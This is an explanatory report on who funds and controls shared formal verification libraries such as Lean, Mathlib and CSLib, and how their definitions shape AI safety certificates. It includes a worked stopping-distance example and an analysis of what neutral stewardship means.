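# Neutral governance and single-funder control of shared verification libraries

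## What a safety certificate takes from a shared library

A shared verification library is a collection of machine-readable definitions, models and proved theorems on which many parties build their own proofs. Engineers use such libraries to prove that a program, a chip or a control system meets a stated requirement, and some researchers hope to prove the same of AI systems before anyone trusts them with a power grid or a car. Each library has a steward, which may be a person, team or organisation, that decides what enters it and under what rules. When one company, AI developer or government supplies most of a library's funding, everyone else who relies on the library has reason to ask whether that funder can distort it. How far a funder could do so depends on what a proof takes from the library.

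### Proofs, kernels and imports

A formal proof is an argument in which every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic, so a computer can check it. Ordinary mathematical proofs leave gaps for expert readers to fill. People write formal proofs with a proof assistant, a program that helps them build the argument and then checks it. The main one in this report is Lean, which both mathematicians and software engineers use.

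Lean users rarely spell out every step of a proof. They write a short script that calls tactics, small programs that search for the missing steps, and Lean turns the result into a proof object, a single expression that contains the whole argument. The kernel, another small program, then accepts or rejects the proof object. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that nobody has to trust the tactics, because the kernel will reject any bad proof object that a faulty tactic produces. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a kernel, describes the central test, in which the kernel works out what the proof object proves and compares that with the theorem the user stated.

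A Lean file usually opens with import lines. Each line loads the definitions and theorems of another file, which the author can then use by name. Many files import Mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics.

A theorem's meaning can depend on an imported definition, as in this example from Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *CSLib*. CSLib is a computer science library for Lean, and its founders include staff of Amazon and Google DeepMind. One file defines a measure of computation time that goes up by one wherever the programmer places a "tick". Another file imports that definition, sets out merge sort (a standard way to put a list in order) with one tick at each comparison, and states that the time for a list of n items is at most n × log₂ n, with the logarithm rounded up. For eight items the limit is 24, and only the imported definition and the placing of the ticks make that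 mean 24 comparisons rather than 24 seconds. If the programmer had left the ticks out, every list would sort in time zero, so the theorem would still be true and the kernel would still accept a proof of it. Barrett and colleagues list misplaced ticks among the method's limitations.

Developers have reason to share verified components because verification takes so much work. The formal verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, took more than 20 person-years of proof effort and about 480,000 lines of specification and proof. Few commercial projects can justify that much effort. A developer could instead assemble a reliable system from components that others have already verified, and prove only what is new.

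### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, a group of researchers set out a general framework for proving AI systems safe, called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a safety certificate, which is an auditable, machine-checkable proof that the system satisfies the specification within the world model. If the real world differs from the model, the proof is still valid but no longer guarantees that the system meets the specification in practice.

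Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on these lines. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency describes the goal as a common language and platform for maintaining world models and specifications and checking certificates. In the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann suggests that a specification might set an upper limit on the probability of some harmful outcome, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing.

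Each developer would keep its own AI system and make its own proof about it, but could share some of the rest. The verifier is the easiest part to share, since one kernel can check everybody's proofs. World models can be shared in part, because the physics of braking is the same for every carmaker, while the layout of a particular depot concerns only its owner. Specifications can too, since many parties can use one definition of "collision" and still set different speed limits. ARIA has already paid for one piece of world model that others might want. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, then built a library and mathematical models of the processes they described. A second developer of medicine-delivery software would have little reason to repeat those interviews.

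Besides the saving, sharing gives the parties common definitions. These make it easier for a regulator to accept a vendor's safety case and for one team to build on another's verified component, both of which Ammann wants. If two valid certificates define "safe distance" differently, a regulator may not be able to determine from them which car keeps the longer gap.

### The layers beneath a certificate

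Every certificate ultimately depends on the kernel. A soundness bug, which lets the kernel accept a proof of something false, would undermine them all, and Lean has had at least one such bug.

A safety certificate also depends on axioms, the statements that its proof takes for granted. Ordinary Lean proofs use three standard axioms, and the Lean manual gives a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem. If the list includes any other axiom, the theorem is proved only under that further assumption. The command also reveals unfinished proofs, because Lean treats each gap as an axiom.

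Definitions are harder to police because a kernel checks that a definition is well formed but cannot check whether it is the right one. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes an adversary who changes a definition deep in the dependencies, where no referee will look. The kernel accepts the altered file because nothing in it breaks the rules of logic. The dependencies can also be extensive. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning.

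Some definitions also contain conventions that a newcomer would not guess. In Lean, any number divided by zero equals zero, which saves mathematicians much bookkeeping and does no harm in their work. But in a formula that divides by the braking rate to find stopping distance, the same convention gives a vehicle with no brakes a stopping distance of zero. The formula therefore needs an added condition that the braking rate is above zero.

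Model parameters are the numbers in the world model, such as braking rates, response times and failure rates. A certificate's theorem can include a parameter as a condition ("if the brakes achieve at least 8 m/s²"), where every reader will see it. A library can instead assume the number as an axiom, and then Lean's command for listing axioms will show it. But a library can also define a name to stand for the number, in which case the number appears neither in the theorem nor among the axioms, and a reader has to open the library to find it.

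The top layer is the specification, the formal statement of what counts as safe. A proof can't settle what the specification should be because, as Ammann notes, specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk and whose preferences take priority.

The kernel and the axioms determine whether a proof is valid, and the definitions, parameters and specification determine what it proves. As AI takes over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", in Ammann's words. Developers would keep much of that material in a shared library.

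### A stopping distance, worked through

Suppose that several makers of delivery robots share a library of driving definitions. One component gives the distance a vehicle needs to stop. A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v comes to rest after v/a seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a). The library also fixes a standard braking rate:

```
def brakingRate : ℚ := 8
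def stoppingDistance (v a : ℚ) : ℚ := v^2 / (2 * a)
```

(The symbol ℚ marks a fraction or whole number; speeds are in metres per second and braking rates in metres per second squared.) One maker builds a robot that travels at up to 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, and always keeps 30 m clear of any obstacle ahead. Its certificate imports the library and rests on one claim:

```
stoppingDistance 20 brakingRate < 30
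```

Lean replaces the names with their definitions. The left side becomes 400/16 = 25, which is less than 30. The kernel accepts the proof, and the robot has its certificate.

A braking rate of 8 metres per second squared suits a dry road. Suppose the steward changes the standard rate to 4 to suit a wet one. The wording of the maker's claim stays the same, but its left side is now 400/8, or 50. Since 50 is not less than 30, the claim can't be proved and the certificate fails. The kernel worked correctly both times, and the robot, its brakes and the 30 m gap have not changed.

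An error in the other direction would be dangerous. If the library's value is 8 and the road is wet, a robot that starts to brake 30 m from an obstacle hits it at about 12.6 m/s (46 km/h), even though its certificate is valid.

The certificate depends on whether the braking rate is above or below 6.67 m/s², and reputable figures are close to that threshold. According to *Drivers overestimate stopping distances*, from the AA, a British motoring organisation, the Highway Code allows 75 m of braking from 70 mph, which works out at about 6.53 m/s².

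| Braking rate in the library | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Claim for a 30 m gap | Top speed that fits a 30 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² (dry road) | 25 m | provable | 21.9 m/s |
| 6.53 m/s² (from the Highway Code) | 30.6 m | false | 19.8 m/s |
| 4 m/s² (wet road) | 50 m | false | 15.5 m/s |

The last column shows the practical effect of the choice. A maker that cannot prove its claim can slow its robots down, but at the wet-road figure they would have to run at 15.5 m/s instead of 20. A rival with better brakes or slower robots might lose nothing. So the makers have a commercial interest in this number, even though it looks like plain physics.

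The formula is open to dispute as well as the number. It covers braking only, whereas the AA adds the "thinking distance" that a vehicle travels before the driver reacts. A machine also takes time to respond. If the robot continues at constant speed for 0.2 seconds before braking, the dry-road distance rises from 25 m to 29 m, still within the gap. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to a formal safety rule for self-driving cars, makes the harsher assumption that the vehicle accelerates as hard as it can until it begins to brake. If the robot can accelerate at 2 m/s², the total is 30.05 m, which exceeds the gap by five centimetres, and the certificate fails. All three versions could go into a library under the name "stopping distance".

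### Who settles the number

Real libraries already hold components much like the invented one. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep a safe distance but does not clearly define how large that distance is, as Rizaldi and Immler (2020) point out in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*. So they wrote their own definition in a library for the proof assistant Isabelle. In *Theory Safe_Distance*, they derive the same v²/(2a) and prove that the two cars never collide if the rear car's stopping point falls short of the front car's starting position. They treat both cars as points and assume that neither drives backwards. Each car must slow down, but they do not specify how quickly.

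The obvious remedy for the problem in the robot example is to leave the numbers open, as others have done. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal proof of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rule, treats the limits on acceleration, braking and reaction time as preconditions. A library built this way has less power over its users, because each certificate has to state its own figures. But somebody must still decide which figures are good enough for a public road, and an open parameter doesn't settle the choice of formula or the meaning of "collision".

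States and standards bodies have begun to supply figures and assumptions for cars. *Overview of P2846* (2022), a presentation from the engineering standards body IEEE, cites a German regulation on automated lane keeping that lets designers assume vehicles ahead will brake at no more than 10 m/s². It says regulations at the time contained no other assumptions of this kind. A higher braking figure is more cautious, because a car ahead that stops faster leaves less room behind it. IEEE published its own standard later that year. The standard sets a minimum list of assumptions about how other road users may reasonably behave, and in 2025 IEEE extended it to lane changes and further kinds of road user, according to the working group's page, *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*.

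Most of the terms in a world model for an AI system would have no definition in a law or standard such as the Highway Code. For these terms, the library entry may be the only precise definition anyone has, and developers will use it because it is available and compiles. Whoever sets the shared definitions therefore partly determines what every certificate means. Their control is only partial because a developer can state its own assumptions and a careful regulator can read the library, at least while it is short enough.

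Even people building the tools have not settled who should have that power. ARIA's programme ends at the end of 2027, and Ammann lists stewardship of the open-source commons it will leave behind among the things still to work out. Candidates include the developers, a standards body, a government agency and an independent foundation, and any of them would need funding.

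## Paying for a library and controlling it

Any steward of a shared library will need funding, but a funder does not automatically gain formal power over the library. There are five formal powers, called control rights.

- The right to approve changes. In the braking example, its holders decide whether the standard rate stays at 8 m/s² or drops to 4. Most projects give this right to a group of maintainers.
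- The right to publish releases. Most users work from numbered versions of a library, so a correction does not reach them until somebody publishes a version that contains it.
- The right to hold the name. Anyone may copy an open-source library, but a regulator who asks for a certificate based on a particular library will usually mean the copy that carries its name.
- The right to appoint people. Its holders choose the maintainers and managers, and can usually remove them.
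- The right to amend the rules. Its holders can reassign all the other rights.

One party can hold all five, as a company does when it publishes its own library and takes no outside contributions. Several parties can also share them, each holding some. If a company owned the name while volunteers approved the changes, the company could not alter the braking rate, but it could move the name to another copy of the library with a different rate.

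Some rights take longer to use than others. A maintainer can change a number today, but someone who can only appoint maintainers may have to wait for a vacancy and then find a candidate who shares their view.

### Influence without control rights

A funder with none of these rights can still affect what a steward decides, and an economic theory of ownership partly explains why. A contract gives each party some specific rights, but it cannot provide for everything, so someone has to decide whatever it does not cover. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart called the power to do so residual rights of control and defined an asset's owner as the party that holds them. Hart and John Moore extended the idea in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), which treats the ability to exclude others from using the asset as the owner's basic power.

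The theory predicts that people will tend to invest less in an asset that others control. Suppose a robot maker spends $1 million on proofs that work with only one library, and moving them to another would cost $600,000. Once the maker has spent the money, the library's steward can impose costs of up to $600,000 on it before the maker would do better to leave. A maker that foresees this will spend less on its proofs, or ask for a say in the library first. The theory is therefore an argument for giving control to the party whose investment matters most.

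An open-source licence lets every user keep and alter a copy of the code, so nobody can exclude users from what already exists. The residual rights that still matter concern the future of the official version, such as the right to decide what goes into the next release and which copy keeps the name.

The same reasoning applies to a gift. The agreement may state what the money is for and give the donor no control rights over the library, but it rarely settles whether the donor will give again, which the donor alone decides.

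A funder's power over a library depends on how badly the library's steward needs the money. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that outsiders gain power over an organisation by supplying what it cannot do without. This reliance, known as resource dependence, grows with the importance of the resource, the supplier's freedom to grant or withhold it, and the lack of other suppliers. If the supplier also depends on the organisation, the supplier's power comes only from the imbalance between the two.

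A small calculation shows how these conditions combine. Let B be a steward's annual budget and s the share that one funder supplies. If the funder left, the steward could replace a fraction r of that money from elsewhere. Now the steward considers a change that the funder would dislike, and it puts the chance that the funder would leave over it at p. A steward that weighs its users' benefit against a year's income will make the change only if the benefit is worth more than

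p × s × B × (1 − r)

In a hypothetical case, one funder supplies 60 per cent of a library's $4 million budget, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it will leave if the steward makes a change it opposes. If the steward could replace none of the money, it would reject any such change worth less than $120,000 to the library's users. If it could replace three-quarters, the threshold would fall to $30,000. With ten equal funders, only one of which objects, the threshold would be $20,000 even if the steward could replace none of the money.

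Because p is the steward's own guess, a funder who has made no threat and has no wish to interfere can still influence a steward who expects interference. A written commitment for several years would bring p close to zero until the last year or so, so the terms of a gift matter as well as its size.

### The Lean FRO and its funders

Leonardo de Moura created Lean at Microsoft in 2013. In 2023 he moved to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, and founded the Lean Focused Research Organization, or Lean FRO, with Sebastian Ullrich. Lean FRO is a nonprofit under Convergent Research, which sets up teams to build tools and infrastructure for science. Lean FRO (2023) announced a five-year mission to make Lean self-sustaining and thanked its first philanthropic funders, the Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin. Counted from that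 announcement, the five years end in July 2028.

The FRO holds most of the control rights over Lean itself. Lean FRO's *People* describes the organization as Lean's principal developer. In its 2024–25 roadmap, Lean FRO welcomed outside contributors but asked new ones to start with less critical components, so its own team kept the parts that everything else depends on. The FRO also hires the engineers and decides what each release contains. Lean FRO's *About* does not state who owns Lean's name or who could amend the FRO's rules.

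An undated page from Lean FRO lists three directors: de Moura, Adam Marblestone of Convergent Research and Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University. It also lists five strategic advisers, including de Moura. He and one other adviser work for AWS, and a third works for Google. Both lists may have changed since, although the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) still describes one of the five, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, as an adviser.

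The FRO's funding has grown since 2023. In July 2025 Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10 million to Lean projects. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*, half went to the FRO to add natural-language features and build a better interface between formal and informal mathematics. The other half went to Mathlib.

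Gerko's gift shows how a donor can influence a project without holding any control rights. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the FRO, wrote in Massot's *Mathlib initiative announcement discussion* (2025), a thread on Lean's public forum, that the money would initially pay for new staff to work on the interface. The roadmap that Lean FRO published for September 2026 to February 2027 opens with that kind of work, including a web-based editor and tools for writing mathematical papers. Gerko is not among the listed directors, but his gift influenced what the FRO would build. The FRO had already planned interface improvements in its 2024–25 roadmap, so the gift probably enlarged an existing plan. Nothing about this was hidden or improper, and most earmarked gifts work the same way.

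Harmonic, an AI start-up, gave a smaller sum in February 2026. Harmonic's *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* explains that the company supports Lean because its Aristotle model relies on it to verify answers.

Amazon's gift followed in July 2026. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* reports "substantial, long-term" support and the largest single donation in the FRO's history, which would make it more than the $5 million Gerko gave a year earlier. Neither the article nor the FRO's own entry about the gift gives an amount or terms. Lean FRO has since listed further support from XTX Markets, also without a figure.

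Suppose the FRO employs 20 people at a total cost of $200,000 each, or $4 million a year. Harmonic's gift would pay for the whole team for about four weeks, and $5 million would pay for 15 months. If Amazon gave $6 million, that would cover 30 per cent of the budget if spread over five years, but more than the whole budget if spent in one. One would therefore need to know the payment schedule and the FRO's accounts, as well as the exact amount, to tell whether Amazon is a single funder, the source without which Lean's development could not go on unchanged.

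### Why Amazon left Lean outside Amazon

Byron Cook, who founded Amazon's Automated Reasoning Group, and Shawn Bice, a vice-president for AI services, told Computer Weekly why Amazon pays an outside body instead of developing Lean itself. They said people find a proof easier to trust when they can examine the tools behind it. Customers, auditors and regulators can inspect tools that a community governs. They added that Lean becomes more useful as its community of developers grows, and that AWS benefits as a member of that community.

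Letting people inspect Lean's code is a good reason to publish it, but doesn't require an independent steward. Amazon could let everyone read the code and still keep all five control rights.

De Moura gave a reason that does bear on independence when Computer Weekly asked him why Lean had to sit outside AWS. He said Lean's strength comes from contributors around the world who build a shared library, and that an independent nonprofit ensures this community keeps growing. Grossman, Hart and Moore's theory supports him. Mathematicians give Mathlib years of work, much of it unpaid, and they would have less reason to do so if one company could decide what became of it. Amazon would then lose contributions it now gets for free. On this account, Amazon gains by giving up ownership, which makes its stated reasons more believable than an appeal to generosity would be.

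That incentive could weaken if Lean comes to need outside contributors less. AI systems now write a large amount of formal mathematics. The Lean FRO runs Tau Ceti, a library for which mathematicians choose the targets and AI agents write the proofs. If a company could produce most of the proofs it wanted with its own models, it would lose less by driving volunteers away. It would still want outsiders to trust the result, so Cook and Bice's point about inspection might still hold even if de Moura's point about contributors no longer did.

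De Moura was also speaking as an Amazon employee. Convergent Research's *Leonardo de Moura* describes him as a scientist at AWS who serves as the FRO's chief architect in his spare time and sits on its board. He was a vice-president and distinguished scientist at AWS, and still the FRO's chief architect, when Lorica interviewed him in October 2026 for *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*

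Amazon therefore supplies the FRO with more than money. If it gave de Moura duties that left him no spare time, the FRO would lose much of its chief architect's attention, and no cash donation could quickly replace someone who has worked on Lean since it began. The FRO had depended on Amazon in this way for three years before the record gift.

His position does not make Lean an Amazon product, though. De Moura had led the project for a decade before he joined AWS, so his authority among Lean users does not come from his employer. He could presumably keep it if he changed employers again, as he did when he left Microsoft. He leads the FRO with Ullrich, its head of engineering.

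### Mathlib and the body that supports it

Mathlib separates money from decisions more clearly. According to the Lean community's *Mathlib maintainers* page, the maintainers have final approval over changes. Hundreds of proposals are under discussion at any time, and the maintainers approve dozens each week. Anyone may nominate a new maintainer, but the current maintainers choose whom to invite. Each maintainer serves a renewable two-year term.

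According to the Lean community's *Admin team* page, members of all the community's teams elect an admin team every year, with one equal vote each. The admin team oversees Mathlib and finds procedures for settling disputes when the maintainers can't agree. An older copy of the page lists nine members, including de Moura, Ullrich and two others who then worked for the FRO.

Gerko's $5 million for Mathlib went to a new body, the Mathlib Initiative. Oliver Nash, a maintainer who now works there, explained in Massot's thread that it is legally a programme of Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that runs research funds for donors. It could later become an independent nonprofit. Nash described it as a group whose job is to support Mathlib and its maintainers. The Initiative's director, Johan Commelin, had already announced that its staff would help review proposed changes but that the maintainers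 would keep the power to decide.

Chris Hughes, a contributor, doubted that outsiders would understand this arrangement. Hughes said the Initiative would be the only legal entity with "Mathlib" in its name, so most people would assume that it ran the library. The legal entity is actually Renaissance Philanthropy, but outsiders could still make that mistake. A government department that wanted a contract for work on Mathlib would need an organisation that could sign one, and the Initiative would seem the obvious one to ask. If enough outsiders treated the Initiative as the owner, it could end up speaking for Mathlib without the maintainers ever giving it that role.

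The maintainers depend on the Initiative's host for administration as well as money. In the same thread, Massot, a mathematician and maintainer, wrote that nobody in the community was competent to handle payroll, hiring and legal work, or even willing to learn. Volunteers who want paid help need an organisation that can employ people, and that organisation can refuse.

Many of the maintainers are volunteers, but some now work for organisations that fund or develop Lean. Of the 28 people on the Lean community's list, five work at the Mathlib Initiative, three at the Lean FRO, one at Google DeepMind and one at Harmonic. The other 18 are at universities and research institutes. Gerko has funded both the Initiative and the FRO, so eight of the people who approve changes to Mathlib work for organisations he has supported.

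This matters mainly because reviewers are scarce. With hundreds of proposals waiting, the order in which people read them largely determines what enters the library and when. Paid reviewers can spend full days on the work, while professors have to fit it around teaching. An employer that asked its staff to start with proposals in one field would speed up that field without changing who has the formal right to approve proposals. The Initiative publishes a task list where anyone can request work. Nash said it would consider every request and close those too far outside its scope, so its priorities are at least partly visible.

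AI reviewers could shift this power to whoever writes the review criteria. In Tau Ceti, the AI-written library, AI reviewers judge each change against set criteria before it can enter. The people who write those criteria have much of the influence that a Mathlib maintainer has, though anyone can read the criteria. Lean FRO describes Tau Ceti as downstream of Mathlib, meaning that it builds on Mathlib without replacing it, so Mathlib's maintainers keep their existing rights over Mathlib.

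### CSLib's two bodies

CSLib, the computer science library that officially launched in February 2026, has made different groups responsible for funding and code from the start. Barrett and colleagues describe a steering committee that secures financial support and guides the overall vision. A team of maintainers decides the technical direction, sets quality standards and manages daily development.

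Five of the committee's six founding members are affiliated with Amazon or Google DeepMind. Jim Grundy, Clark Barrett and de Moura have ties to Amazon, and Pushmeet Kohli and Swarat Chaudhuri are at DeepMind. Barrett signs the launch notice, *Official Announcement* (Barrett, 2026), as a Stanford academic and an Amazon Scholar, and the notice also lists Chaudhuri at the University of Texas at Austin. The only member without a tie to either company is Fabrizio Montesi of the University of Southern Denmark, who is also the lead maintainer.

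The white paper lists five maintainers, including Montesi, Morrison of the Lean FRO and a researcher at ETH Zürich, and gives none of them an Amazon or DeepMind affiliation. A company that wanted a particular definition in CSLib would have to persuade maintainers, most of whom work for someone else.

The two bodies are less separate than they look. By setting the vision, the committee can help decide which areas of computer science receive money and attention, and maintainers have nothing to approve in an area without a definition. The white paper says new maintainers will be invited on merit, but not whether the committee or the existing maintainers will choose them. It gives no procedure for replacing committee members. It also gives no voting rule, so it is unclear how much power Amazon's three seats carry.

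CSLib depends on Amazon for software as well. One of its aims is to let engineers prove things about programs in everyday languages such as Rust and C++, using an intermediate language called Boole. Barrett and colleagues built the first version of Boole on Strata, an open-source framework for defining programming languages. Cook told Computer Weekly that AWS is building Strata. If Amazon changed Strata's design, CSLib's maintainers would have to follow, keep an old version or maintain a copy themselves. Strata is open source, so all three are possible, but the last two would take time.

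Both companies have a clear reason to take part. They build AI systems that write formal proofs, and CSLib should provide training data for such systems, according to the white paper. Easier verification would also help many developers outside the two companies. The main worry would be a conflict over priorities, such as whether to work on models of the hardware that Amazon uses or on models that hospitals need. CSLib is too young to have a public record of handling such conflicts.

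### How far Lean depends on Amazon

People from Amazon are more common on the bodies that advise, raise money or set direction than on those that approve changes to the two libraries. The table counts anyone with an Amazon or Google post under that company, even if they also work for a university or the FRO. The first two rows come from the undated FRO page.

| Body | Members | Amazon | Google or Google DeepMind | Lean FRO or Mathlib Initiative | Other |
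|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean FRO board | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Lean FRO strategic advisers | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mathlib maintainers | 28 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 19 |
| CSLib steering committee | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| CSLib maintainers | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Lean is the exception to this pattern, because its chief architect works for Amazon. Amazon is therefore most closely tied to the layer that all users share, whereas many certificates would use only a small part of Mathlib or CSLib.

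By Pfeffer and Salancik's conditions, the FRO seems to depend on Amazon, but only to a limited extent. The money appears important from its description, and Amazon can decide whether to renew it. But the FRO has other possible funders. Gerko and several foundations have supported it, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use Lean for their own mathematical results. Any of them might pay to keep the FRO going if Amazon stopped, though de Moura's time would be harder to replace than Amazon's money.

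Amazon also depends on Lean, which it uses to verify Cedar, a language in which AWS customers write access rules. Lean FRO's *Lean Powers Secure Software at AWS* reports that AWS releases a new version of Cedar only if its Lean model and proofs are up to date. Cook and Bice listed other uses, including privacy software, the compiler for Amazon's AI chips and controls on AI agents. A serious fault in Lean would damage all of these, so Amazon has a strong interest in a reliable kernel. It has less interest in features that only mathematicians want, so any influence it has is more likely to lower the priority of those features than to loosen the rules of proof.

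The FRO's roadmaps contain items that would suit a large company. The 2024–25 roadmap included support for private build systems, with Google's Bazel and Amazon's Brazil as examples. In the current roadmap, Lean FRO reports that customers have asked for Lean to include tools for AI agents, and it calls those tools strategically important. It also declines to build a debugger, even though users keep asking for one, because it argues that AI agents are already good at finding and fixing bugs.

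These choices are as consistent with a steward that listens to its heaviest users as with corporate influence. The work on Amazon's build system came at least a year before the record gift, and large companies would probably ask for much the same features if they paid nothing. To tell the two apart, one would need a decision on which a funder and most other users wanted different things, and some record of how the steward made it.

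Lean FRO's plan to spread control more widely has made little visible progress. In its 2024–25 roadmap, the FRO said it aimed to move to a foundation model like those of Rust and Linux. Many companies support the Rust and Linux foundations. The roadmap that runs to February 2027 mainly lists technical work and does not mention the move. The FRO may be preparing it elsewhere, but fewer than 18 months of its five-year mission will remain when that roadmap ends.

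The FRO, the Mathlib community and CSLib have published enough to show that Lean's stewards rely on a few donors and on one Amazon employee in particular, but they haven't published the size or terms of the largest gift. None of this is evidence of misuse, and they have published no case in which Amazon, Google DeepMind or Gerko pressed them to change a definition, reject a contribution or hold back a release.

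## What it means for a steward to be neutral

People who don't want one company to control a shared library often propose a neutral steward. "Neutral" can mean at least four things, and a steward may be neutral in one sense but not another.

- Neutrality of money means that no single source dominates the steward's income.
- Neutrality of decision means that no party can decide alone what goes into the library. The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, uses the word this way: no single person, company or other organisation may control or direct an Apache project.
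- Neutrality of access means that all users get the library on the same terms, with the same licence, the same release dates and the same chance of a review for their proposals. CNCF, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, asks for something similar when it tells its software projects not to favour one company over others that offer the same services.
- Neutrality of content means that no definition in the library favours one party. A fixed braking rate can fail this test, as in the stopping-distance example, where it would slow some makers' robots and not others.

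Outsiders can check whether a steward is neutral on money, decisions and access by reading its accounts, rules and licence. To check whether the content is neutral, somebody has to read the library's definitions and work out who gains from them.

Under Apache's guide, a project's decisions can be neutral even if its funding is not. One company may pay for the development and make most of the contributions, and Apache sets no quota. Apache looks at whether people outside the dominant organisation can influence the project's direction. A new project can't become a full Apache project while its members make decisions in private and announce them later, build releases on a company's own machines, or hold roles because of who employs them.

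### Impartiality, independence and openness

Standards bodies often don't distinguish neutrality from other virtues. ERA's *Impartiality*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency, gives the definition from the international standard for bodies that certify products. That standard defines impartiality as the "presence of objectivity", and a note lists independence, neutrality, fairness and balance as other words for it. The standard for testing laboratories has nearly the same note, but with "independence" deleted, as NIST's *Impartiality*, from the US standards institute, points out. The narrower list makes sense for laboratories because a carmaker's own laboratory can measure brakes honestly without being independent of the carmaker.

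*Our Fundamental Principles*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, distinguishes between impartiality, neutrality and independence. Impartiality means helping people according to their needs alone. Neutrality means taking no side in hostilities or in political, racial, religious or ideological controversies. Independence means having enough autonomy to act on the Red Cross movement's principles at all times.

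A steward can have any of these qualities without the others. Suppose two robot makers propose different definitions of a collision, and the steward studies both and adopts the better one. It has acted impartially but has also taken a side. A maintainer who works for one of the makers might make the same decision just as fairly, but would not be independent.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2025) requires the standards developers it accredits to be open to everyone with a direct and material interest, without undue financial barriers. A separate rule forbids dominance by any one interest, person or organisation. Openness alone would not prevent this, because one company could send more people than everyone else. ANSI also asks for a balance of interests, but *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) reports that balance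 has no generally accepted definition and that standards bodies apply it in very different ways.

The Red Cross movement treats neutrality as a means of keeping the trust of all sides so that relief work can go on, according to the ICRC's *Red Cross and Red Crescent Principles*. A library's steward has a similar reason to be neutral, since companies will invest less in a library that a rival controls.

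### O'Mahony's five principles

Research on open-source software gives the most detailed account of what keeps one company from controlling a project. O'Mahony (2007), in *The governance of open source initiatives*, drew on fieldwork from 2000 to 2002 in four large communities: Apache, Debian, GNOME and the Linux Standards Base. The evidence came from more than 80 informants, observation and project documents. O'Mahony identified five principles of community management, each of which would require something different of a verification library.

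- Independence means that the project does not rely on any one organisation's resources and that employers have no authority over its decisions. A library would need several sources of money, and a maintainer who moved from one robot maker to another would keep the same powers. GNOME goes further. If one firm's people win a majority on its board, somebody has to step down.
- Pluralism means that competing approaches can coexist and that no group becomes permanently dominant. A library would need a way to settle conflicts between camps that want different definitions, and some turnover among its leaders.
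- Representation means that contributing members have a voice in decisions about the whole project and can hold its leaders to account. Any Debian member can propose a vote to recall the leader. A library would have to decide who counts as a member. A hospital that buys certified software may never contribute a proof, so a rule limited to contributors would leave it out.
- Decentralised decision-making means that the project spreads decision rights among its members. Specialists in vehicle dynamics might approve the braking definitions, while elected representatives decided who could use the library's name. Discussions would have to be public, so that newcomers could learn enough to join in.
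- Autonomous participation means that people can contribute on their own terms. Anyone could offer a proof or definition to the library, whether or not it matched a funder's priorities, and would find some help in learning how.

Mathlib meets several of these requirements in part. Commelin (2022) wrote that its 25 maintainers at the time reviewed proposals and ran the website, but in practice also represented the community and discussed funding. The reorganisation Commelin announced would move many of their private discussions into public channels, in line with O'Mahony's fourth principle. Mathlib does less well on turnover, because the Lean community expects to renew each maintainer's term unless the maintainer has become inactive or wants to leave.

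O'Mahony's five principles describe how four successful communities worked. The essay does not test whether projects that follow them make better decisions, and a library could satisfy all five and still contain a slanted definition.

### Three hard cases

The four senses of neutrality give different verdicts on three arrangements that a verification library might plausibly adopt.

| Arrangement | Money | Decision | Access | Content |
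|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm runs a library under an open licence | No | No | Only for what it publishes | Up to the firm |
| A foundation has many paying members, but one company employs the maintainers | Yes | On paper only | Yes, if review is fair | At risk |
| One donor pays for everything and has no say | No | Yes, if the steward can refuse the donor | Yes | Up to the steward |

The firm with an open licence runs what researchers call a sponsored project. P2P Foundation's *Autonomous vs Sponsored Open Source Community* quotes Joel West and O'Mahony, who call a project autonomous only if it is independent of any one firm and managed by its community. The licence gives everyone the published code on equal terms, but the firm can still choose what to publish. CNCF warns against vendors who hold back essential features to sell a closed version. The owner of a verification library might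 publish the definitions and charge for the tactics that make proofs about them practical. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the owner was holding back tactics on purpose, because a feature can also be missing for reasons CNCF accepts, such as a lack of people or money.

A firm can give up control later, but few do so fully. Of the 12 company-founded open-source projects that O'Mahony and West studied, only two let the wider community decide on releases. Attracting outsiders can also take years. Eclipse, a set of programming tools that began inside IBM, needed more than four and a half years to build a diverse group of developers.

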